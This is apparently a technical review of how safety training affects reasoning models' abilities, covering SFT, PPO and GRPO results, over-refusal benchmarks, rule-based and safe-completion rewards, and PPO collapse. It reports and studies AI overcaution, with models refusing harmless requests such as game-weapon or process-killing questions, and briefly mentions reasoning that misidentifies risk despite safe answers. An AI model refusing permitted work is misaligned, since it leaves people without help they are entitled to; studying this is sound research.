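A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it gives a final answer. Its architecture is usually the same as a chat model's (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*). Developers typically take a chat model and either reward it for correct answers or fine-tune it on a stronger reasoning model's working. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill family by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's working.

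Reasoning models are often less safe than chat models. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with a Qwen chat model of the same size. On prompts that try to draw out deceptive content, the chat model scored 0.91 for safety and the reasoning model scored 0.35. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, scored 0.90 without it and 0.71 with it. Developers therefore have a reason to run another round of safety training after the model has learned to reason.

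Safety training could weaken a model's reasoning because refusal examples train it to decide quickly, whereas a hard problem may require it to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Small losses in accuracy also compound over long solutions. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole solution correctly 61% of the time. If safety training lowers the accuracy of each step to 98%, that falls to 36%.

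### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety training weakened the reasoning of s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that had learned to reason from worked examples. The researchers fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, using either DirectRefusal or a sample of SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, every answer has the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the answers come from a large R1-Distill model that reasons at length before it responds. The last column shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 1,000 unseen prompts.

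| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the drop after SafeChain amounts to three questions. The losses after DirectRefusal are far too large to be chance, and they left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

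DirectRefusal also lowered the GPQA scores of two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, LIMO, by 8 points without making it safer. Before the training, 29.5% of LIMO's answers were harmful, compared with 30.5% after.

Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for every safety run, so their results do not measure the effect of PPO. Their training sets also contained only harmful prompts, so they included no examples of prompts the model should still answer.

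Training on the same refusals can weaken reasoning much less. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included DirectRefusal among its baselines. It lowered the average reasoning score of Qwen3-4B from 74.5 to 74.3 and that of the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model from 67.7 to 62.9. Qwen3-4B also became only slightly safer, so the training may have changed it less.

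The learning rate may explain part of the difference between studies. Huang and colleagues used ten times the rate in Jia and colleagues' supervised runs. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 carefully filtered examples, its average on four reasoning tests stayed at 54.5. The training data also matter. On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 raised the average slightly, from 67.7 to 68.1, while another safety dataset, R2D-R1, lowered it to 59.9. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that the R2D method consistently weakened reasoning. Its own method, which trains a model to judge a request before reasoning about it, largely preserved reasoning.

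### Training on text unlike the model's own

Training on SafeChain lowered the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's GPQA score by only 1 point. A related R1-Distill model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data harms a model less when it resembles what the model would write itself.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having the model rewrite its own training data. They asked s1.1-7B to restate the reasoning from each safety example in its own words, then the answer. They kept the original wording whenever the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or turned into commentary on the instructions. Then they fine-tuned the model separately on the original and the rewritten examples, with the same settings.

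Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows the scores afterwards. R1-ACT examples follow a fixed pattern of understanding the request and then assessing its harm.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe, original text | Safe, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
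| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting the training text prevented about three quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original text and to 60.1 with the rewritten text. Training on the rewritten text also left this model somewhat easier to jailbreak. It gave safe answers to 82.0% of one set of disguised requests, compared with 91.6% when trained on the original text.

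Xie and colleagues also tested s1.1-7B with 600 DirectRefusal examples, varying the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. A separate experiment that increased the amount of original data apparently included the same condition of 600 examples with none rewritten, but accuracy there was 16.4%. Single runs may therefore vary by more than ten points, though that would not explain the whole increase.

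These results support the idea that unfamiliar text causes much of the damage. But rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's one fixed thought with many different ones, and that variety alone might help. Xie and colleagues also found that models scored lower when the wording of their mathematics answers had drifted further from the original model's. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different solutions.

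*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples from scratch, under an instruction to refuse harmful requests. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, supervised training on such examples changed the average reasoning scores of both R1-Distill models by no more than half a point.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that self-written examples remove only one cause of the loss in reasoning ability, because the examples stay fixed while the model changes. In their method, the model writes new answers throughout training and learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that has a safety instruction in its prompt. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed self-written examples.

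They also measured where a safety instruction changes a model's token probabilities on harmful requests. The change was greatest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Refusing may therefore require changing only a small part of each answer, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains equally on every token. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers, which is the usual explanation for why it forgets less, so one might expect it to avoid much of the safety tax.

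### Direct tests of PPO

In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence on PPO, because they used it as a baseline for their own method. They trained R1-Distill models of three sizes with PPO. The reward was a single judgment of whether a response was safe.

| Test | 1.5B: before | 1.5B: PPO | 7B: before | 7B: PPO | 14B: before | 14B: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
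| AIME24 | 30.00 | 26.67 | 56.67 | 53.33 | 66.67 | 60.00 |
| MATH500 | 79.80 | 79.80 | 92.80 | 92.20 | 94.00 | 92.40 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.25 | 12.65 | 39.76 | 31.33 | 50.00 | 45.18 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.24 | 64.02 | 89.63 | 84.76 | 88.41 | 93.90 |
| MMLU | 41.41 | 37.32 | 48.62 | 48.86 | 67.65 | 69.56 |
| Average of these tests | 45.94 | 44.09 | 65.50 | 62.10 | 73.35 | 72.21 |
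| Safety average | 30.98 | 77.95 | 44.03 | 83.50 | 60.80 | 75.85 |

The safety average for the original 14-billion-parameter model comes from its eight individual scores, because the paper's printed average, 65.80, does not match them.

PPO made every model much safer and lowered its general average by 1 to 3.4 points. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was in programming, where it solved 14 fewer of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems and 8 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 8 fewer on LiveCodeBench but 9 more on HumanEval, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. GRPO with the same kind of reward lowered the averages by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points, almost the same as PPO.

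PPO had only a small advantage over supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 in the same tests. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the two methods were nearly equal in safety, and PPO's general average was 0.6 points higher. At 14 billion, PPO's general average was 3.5 points higher, but the supervised model was clearly safer, with a safety average of 87.22.

Models sometimes gave safe answers even when their written reasoning did not correctly identify the risk in a request. One test scores both the reasoning and the final answer. After PPO, the 14-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 98% of the time, but its reasoning identified the risk only 12% of the time, down from 38%. PPO improved the reasoning score at the two smaller sizes, so the decline is not a general effect of the algorithm. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the same weakness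 by training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and rewarding both the reasoning and the final answer.

### A reward with several parts

SAVeR², the method that Sun and colleagues were proposing, has three stages:

1. A short supervised warm-up teaches the model to assess a request, identify any harmful intent and refuse with a reason. It uses only 100 prompts, with answers from a stronger model.
2. The warmed-up model answers a large pool of prompts several times, and the researchers select those of medium difficulty. They drop the easiest tenth, on which the model already succeeds so often that it would learn little.
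3. GRPO trains the model on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests, and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the reasoning examines the request for danger, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful, safe advice. The reward is the sum of these scores. Reasoning problems are rewarded separately, for example by checking the final number or testing the program. The method also adjusts each safety update so that it does not directly oppose the reasoning update.

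Sun and colleagues call the safety rewards "verifiable", but the term usually refers to a fixed rule that a program can check, which is how Wang and colleagues define it. A language model's judgment can be wrong or exploited, although GPT-4o agreed with human graders at least 90% of the time on each point.

The general average rose by 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 at 7 billion and rose by 0.5 at 14 billion. At every size, safety improved more than with plain PPO or GRPO. The claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong, because the 7-billion-parameter model solved 10 fewer LiveCodeBench problems than before. Continued training on reasoning problems explains part of the better average. When the researchers left those problems out of the training mixture, the model's score fell from 93.06 to 90.60 on MATH500 and from 33.73 to 30.13 on LiveCodeBench.

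### When the cost appears

Jia and colleagues found no drop in average reasoning scores after safety training with REINFORCE++, which keeps PPO's clipping and KL penalty but has no value model. They used the STAR-1 prompts and an existing reward model. In one safety test, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model refused 26% of harmful requests before training and 66% after, compared with 59% after supervised training on STAR-1. Its reasoning average rose from 54.5 to 55.9. Qwen3-8B's reasoning average rose from 67.7 to 68.5, although its GPQA score fell by 1.2 points.

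The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning preserves a model's tendency to consider alternatives. To test this, they measured how uncertain the model was about its next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in its mathematical reasoning. The average entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, was 3.12 before safety training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised fine-tuning. Despite its lower entropy, the supervised model's average reasoning score did not fall.

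Chen and colleagues used plain GRPO for safety training and found that it weakened reasoning in some models. The table shows one average for their three tests of harmful answers and another for their four reasoning tests.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: after GRPO | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 76.1 | 78.1 |
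| R1-Distill 7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 67.7 | 63.3 |

Reasoning scores fell only in the models that became much safer. The gain on Qwen3-8B is also doubtful. It came entirely from GPQA, where the original model scored 50.7 and all eight trained versions scored between 57.8 and 61.3, including the one trained on DirectRefusal. Jia and colleagues measured the same model at 59.5 on GPQA before any safety training, so the starting score in this experiment may have been too low. On the other three tests, GRPO lowered each of the model's scores by less than a point.

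GRPO may have changed the Qwen3 models so little because it often had no training signal. In their preliminary runs, Chen and colleagues found that all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups, which makes every advantage in those groups zero. They showed that an entropy bonus, a common addition that rewards varied output, can in such cases spread probability over more kinds of unsafe answer.

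Their own method, Beacon, adds supervised training on safe reference answers to GRPO and applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts. On the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, it reduced harmful answers to 8.2%, and the model's average reasoning score rose slightly, to 67.9. Safety training can therefore make a model much safer without weakening its reasoning.

### The studies side by side

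Higher is better in the last two columns. The studies used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Model | Algorithm | Training data or reward | Safety | Reasoning or general average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SFT | short refusals | 39.6 → 99.2 | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SFT | reasoned answers (SafeChain) | 39.6 → 69.2 | 63.4 → 56.3 |
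| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | SFT | short refusals, rewritten | 38.3 → 96.3 | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | SFT | STAR-1 | 26 → 59 | 54.5 → 54.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | REINFORCE++ | learned reward model | 26 → 66 | 54.5 → 55.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | GRPO | plain safety reward | 42.1 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 67.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | PPO | single safety judgment | 44.0 → 83.5 | 65.5 → 62.1 |
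| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | GRPO | single safety judgment | 44.0 → 78.7 | 65.5 → 61.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | GRPO (SAVeR²) | four safety scores plus reasoning problems | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |

PPO can make a small reasoning model much safer while lowering its benchmark scores by a few points, and GRPO lowers them by about the same amount. Both drops are far smaller than the collapse that followed supervised training on short refusals. Supervised training doesn't always do such damage, though. In Jia and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on STAR-1 with a low learning rate didn't lower scores on average. The choice of data and settings seems to matter more than the choice between PPO and supervised training.

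Reinforcement learning can also seriously reduce general ability if the training recipe is unsuitable. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Alpha-Align, which uses a deliberately simple reward, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average general-ability score by 9 points. The largest fall was on MMLU, from 67.65 to 51.05. Both this result and the PPO figures come from researchers who were promoting a different method and may have tuned the baselines less carefully, so well-tuned PPO could reduce general ability less than it did in these tests.

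Evidence on large models is limited. Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), which DeepSeek had already safety-trained. Its final answers were safe 98.8% of the time, up from 94.6%, and its reasoning identified the risk 73% of the time, up from 38%. MMLU, the only general test they reported for this model, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so it is a poor measure of any loss in mathematics or programming.

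## Does safety training cause needless refusals or poorer writing?

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests even when its scores on ability tests barely change. The main cause is a reward or training set that does too little to encourage answering, and developers have reduced needless refusals by correcting the reward or the data. Poorer writing has other causes. RLHF of any kind can make a model's answers more alike, and a failed PPO run can leave a model unable to finish its sentences.

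### Why refusal is the easy answer

A refusal is almost never harmful, so a reward for harmlessness alone favours refusing everything. Suppose half of the training prompts are harmful, and a harmless reply scores 1 and a harmful one 0. A policy that refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and answers 95% of the harmless ones averages 0.975, while a policy that refuses everything averages 1. If needless refusals also score 0, the first policy averages 0.95 and the second 0.5.

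*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes needless refusals in a model trained with PPO at OpenAI. After a first run on human safety data, the model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but their instructions did not say how often a harmless prompt should come with a badly rated refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety examples made up just 1% of its training data. The researchers then added a badly rated refusal to every harmless prompt, and the next model no longer refused everything.

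*Llama 2* reports a milder version of the problem, in which false refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. They stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 1 in 2,000 even with all the safety data. They were much more common on a set of borderline prompts, and the model had particular trouble with harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb". The average helpfulness score hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that average would have missed the increase in false refusals.

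PPO does not necessarily cause refusals of ordinary requests. Janiak and colleagues found that, with little randomness in sampling, their PPO model needlessly refused at most 1.4% of prompts on three sets of ordinary instructions, compared with at most 1.3% for the supervised model it started from. However, they had tuned the KL penalty to avoid a steep rise in false refusals, and the prompts were not designed to look harmful.

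### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Ordinary prompts seldom trigger over-refusal, so researchers test for it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 by hand for *XSTest*. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others mention violence in a safe setting, such as building a weapon in the game Minecraft. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful counterparts, often made by changing a few words, because a model that complied with everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

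Researchers read every answer and recorded how often each model refused harmless prompts. In a partial refusal, the model objects but also gives some or all of the answer.

| Model | Refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with Meta's original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
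| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Removing the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, eliminated more than half of Llama 2's full refusals, so training was not the only cause. With the prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings such as games and sports. It often refused even after identifying the setting. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words. Mistral 7B avoided the problem, but without its safety prompt it complied with even the most harmful requests.

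Many newer models answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts, so researchers needed a harder test. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each one as five borderline prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The benchmark also has a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused. The table shows how often several models refused prompts in the hard set.

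| Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

Some of the improvement came with a loss of safety. The later GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Gemini, by contrast, became much safer as it refused more. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). But a developer can do well on both measures. GPT-4 models were much safer than the later GPT-3.5 Turbo and refused about as few harmless prompts.

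Llama's improvement coincided with Meta's change from PPO to DPO, but Meta had also added harmless prompts that resembled adversarial ones to the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become equally safe. If extra safety data raises false refusals, as it did for Llama 2, small models may refuse more harmless requests than large ones at the same level of safety.

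The percentages on the hard set exaggerate how often users meet a needless refusal, because the set consists of prompts that models had already refused. Some of those prompts may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful, which would be 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard set. Good models should refuse harmful prompts, so selecting refused prompts could have left an unusually large share of them in the hard set, unless later checks removed them.

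Benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model. Llama 3.1 405B refused only 6.0% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, but *FalseReject* (2025) found that it complied with only 56% of a different set of harmless prompts. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78%, and DeepSeek-R1 with 88%. A low refusal rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a developer has solved the problem of needless refusals.

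### Refusals and reasons in the training data

The content of the safety examples can matter more than their number. The answer in a typical example contains a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a reason for refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the statement alone, the reason alone, or both. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each version answered.

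| Number of safety examples | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

With 2,048 examples, the version trained on refusal statements alone answered only 16% of the harmless prompts. All of these versions complied with at most 6% of the prompts in each of two harmful sets, so the extra needless refusals added almost no safety. Training on a stock refusal probably teaches a model to repeat it whenever a prompt looks suspicious, whereas a reason has to refer to something in the request.

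*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training examples in which the model considers whether a request is safe before answering. As the share of such examples in Llama 2 7B's safety data rose from none to all, needless refusals fell, with no loss of safety or general performance. Larger models benefited more. Both papers used supervised examples, so they show that data can cause over-refusal without reinforcement learning.

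### Rule-based rewards

With PPO, developers can correct the reward directly. GPT-4's training had already used a classifier that applied a written rubric to each answer. Mu and colleagues broke such a rubric into small yes-or-no statements, for example that an answer refuses the request, contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The software then adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

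total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a number such as one of these probabilities and each w is its weight. To choose the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they reduced

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a program. The helpfulness model gives a correct answer 1.0 and a refusal 0.9, so the loss is 0.9. Now suppose the statement "the answer refuses" has a weight of −2, and its probability is 0.01 for the correct answer and 0.98 for the refusal. The correct answer's total becomes 0.98 and the refusal's becomes −1.06, so the loss falls to zero. Different rules apply when the model should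 refuse.

PPO uses this total reward during training. If the policy refuses a harmless request, it loses points immediately, whereas an ordinary reward model can penalise the refusal only if it learned to from its training comparisons. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which they used to tune the grading model's instructions. The method depends on a capable grader. The largest judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

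Mu and colleagues compared three large PPO models. One learned only from helpfulness data, another also learned from human safety ratings, including the corrected refusals, and the third used the rules.

| Measure | Helpfulness only | Human safety ratings | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, judged by people | 6.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Needless refusals, judged by people | 1.9% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
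| Unsafe answers to harmful prompts from real users | 30.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Needless refusals on XSTest | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| Lambada | 90.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| GPQA | 38.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 |

Training on human safety ratings made the model very safe but increased its needless refusals about eightfold. Training with rules avoided most of those refusals but led to more unsafe answers. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they give the best F1 score, which here weights safety and avoiding needless refusals equally. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings.

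XSTest seems to understate how often the model refuses needlessly. The human evaluation included about 283 harmless prompts, 198 of them from XSTest, and its 15.3% rate means roughly 43 needless refusals. At the automatic grader's 4.5% rate for XSTest, only about 9 of those would be on XSTest prompts. If people and the grader judged refusals alike, most of the others were responses to the 85 or so harmless requests that real users had written and a filter had flagged as unsafe.

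The ability scores are some of the best evidence on whether safety training with PPO makes a model less capable, because all three models had the same helpfulness training. Comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of safety training, including its supervised examples. The largest drop was 1.5 points on MMLU, for the model trained with rules. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Safety training had no clear effect on these four tests, although safety training with human ratings greatly increased needless refusals. The tests did not include programming or long mathematical solutions, where the reasoning models had lost more.

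### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Rules of this kind still divide requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, but some information has both good and bad uses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

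OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to judge the answer. One reward model scores the answer's safety s from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer alternative. With invented scores, four answers to the ignition question might compare like this:

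| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Advice on safety standards and certified equipment | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same advice with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal is no longer an easy way to get a high reward. But multiplication does not make safety an absolute requirement. In this example, the answer with a small violation gets the higher reward because the violation makes it much more helpful. Safe RLHF instead sets an explicit limit on average harm.

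The method begins with a supervised stage that teaches three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow, for example, a general overview of how car thieves work, while still forbidding detailed help that would make a crime easier.

To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. Outside reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of its answers that they rated clearly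 unsafe was a third lower.

An automatic grader also scored the two models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safety improved on requests with unclear intent and stayed about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose by more than one point out of four on malicious requests, but only slightly on harmless ones. The scale exaggerates the gain on malicious requests, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores at least 2. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that safe completions improve refusals than that they prevent needless ones. Yuan and colleagues did not name their reinforcement learning algorithm, so the result supports this kind of reward but provides little evidence about PPO.

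*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method adjusts a model's internal activity while the model writes, aiming to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### When PPO training collapses

A model may also start refusing because its training has failed. In some PPO runs by Lin and colleagues, OpenLLaMA-3B suddenly began refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. Its average answer became shorter and its reward dropped sharply. The falling reward distinguishes this failure from ordinary over-refusal, in which the model refuses because the reward model scores refusals well.

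The strength of the KL penalty, β, affected when the model collapsed. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller β led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed so early that it ended up worse than with β at 0.05. This pattern appeared across more than 20 runs. The threshold is specific to this set-up, since InstructGPT and Llama 2 both trained with smaller values.

The value model may have caused the policy to collapse. Its loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. Suppose answers to a prompt earn an average reward of 1, but the value model predicts 3. Even a good answer that earns 2 is then worse than predicted, so PPO makes it less probable. The probability has to go to other text, which may be nonsense. But Lin and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause, and changing the value model's learning rate brought no significant improvement.

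Training was also unstable with batches of 128 or 2,048 answers, so the researchers used 512. When training collapsed, they tried restoring the policy from three rounds before the collapse and restarting the value model. Training still tended to collapse after another 10 to 20 rounds, but the policy reached a much higher reward first. These results suggest a problem with the optimisation rather than the safety data, although the researchers did not run the same test without Anthropic's harmlessness examples.

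### When answers become more alike

Even a stable PPO run can narrow a model's style. Suppose the reference model writes in three styles equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would choose the top style over the middle one only 52.5% of the time. But with β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one style over another by exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148. The optimal policy would use the top style 99.3% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but it can still make the model use one style far more than the others when labelers only slightly prefer it.

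PPO can make a model's output less varied with any reward, even one unrelated to safety. Robert Kirk and colleagues studied this effect in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), using instruction following and summarisation. According to Janiak and colleagues' summary, models trained with PPO handled unfamiliar prompts better than supervised models did, but their output was less varied.

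Janiak and colleagues' own measurements are less clear. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, whether one implied another, and how varied their wording was. PPO and DPO models' answers generally varied less in meaning than the supervised model's. But PPO's average score across the three measures equaled or slightly exceeded the supervised model's on all four test sets at the higher of two levels of randomness. The preference data mixed ordinary and safety examples, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

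The paper also concludes that PPO kept answers brief while DPO made them longer. The evidence for PPO is doubtful because the paper's figures again conflict. In one table, PPO's answers were judged at least as concise as the reference answers 64% of the time on familiar instructions, while another table implies 31%. The automatic judge also agreed with human annotators on only 63% of judgments about conciseness.

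Safety data has a more direct effect on how a model words its refusals. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Some uniformity is also intentional, since their guidelines for certain requests called for a brief apology and a plain statement that the model could not help. A medium-sized model trained only for helpfulness never refused in this style, while one trained on human safety ratings did 94% of the time.

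The training method may affect how useful a refusal is, even when the preference data is the same. Janiak and colleagues checked whether refusals of harmful requests explained the risks or offered ethical alternatives. On the DataAdvisor prompts, with low sampling randomness, the DPO model's refusals were at least as constructive as the reference answers 56% of the time, compared with 22% for the PPO model. Both models almost always avoided giving a harmful answer.

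## What reduces the loss of ability?

A stronger KL penalty can preserve some ability, and so can rewriting safety examples in the model's own words. Developers can also keep training the model on older data, average its weights with those of an earlier version, or remove the part of each update that would disturb other tasks. Of these methods, only mixing in pretraining data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, has published results for a very large model trained with PPO.

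### Adding pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues called their version PPO-ptx. It maximises

average of [ r(answer) − β × log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) ] + γ × average of log π(text)

The part in square brackets is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The added term, weighted by γ, is the pretraining objective, which is the log-probability that the policy gives to passages from GPT-3's original training data. If an update makes the model worse at predicting French, the French passages become less probable and the objective falls, whereas the KL penalty may not reflect the damage.

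The main models used a γ of 27.8. For every answer the policy wrote, the software also drew eight pretraining examples at random, or about 2 million over the whole run. At each step it calculated one gradient from the answers and another from the pretraining examples, multiplied the second by 27.8 and added the two. Because the reward and pretraining terms have different scales, a γ of 27.8 doesn't mean that the pretraining examples counted 27.8 times as much as the reward.

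Using eight examples of pretraining text per answer was a compromise, and it doubled the training time. With four, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text as the run went on. With 32, early tests suggested that labelers liked the answers better, but training took several times as long. The largest PPO-ptx run still used far less computation than pretraining GPT-3, at 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640.

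On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any γ of 20 or more restored the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two reading tests. Larger values lowered the reward, though human ratings hardly changed. The table gives the results at 175 billion parameters.

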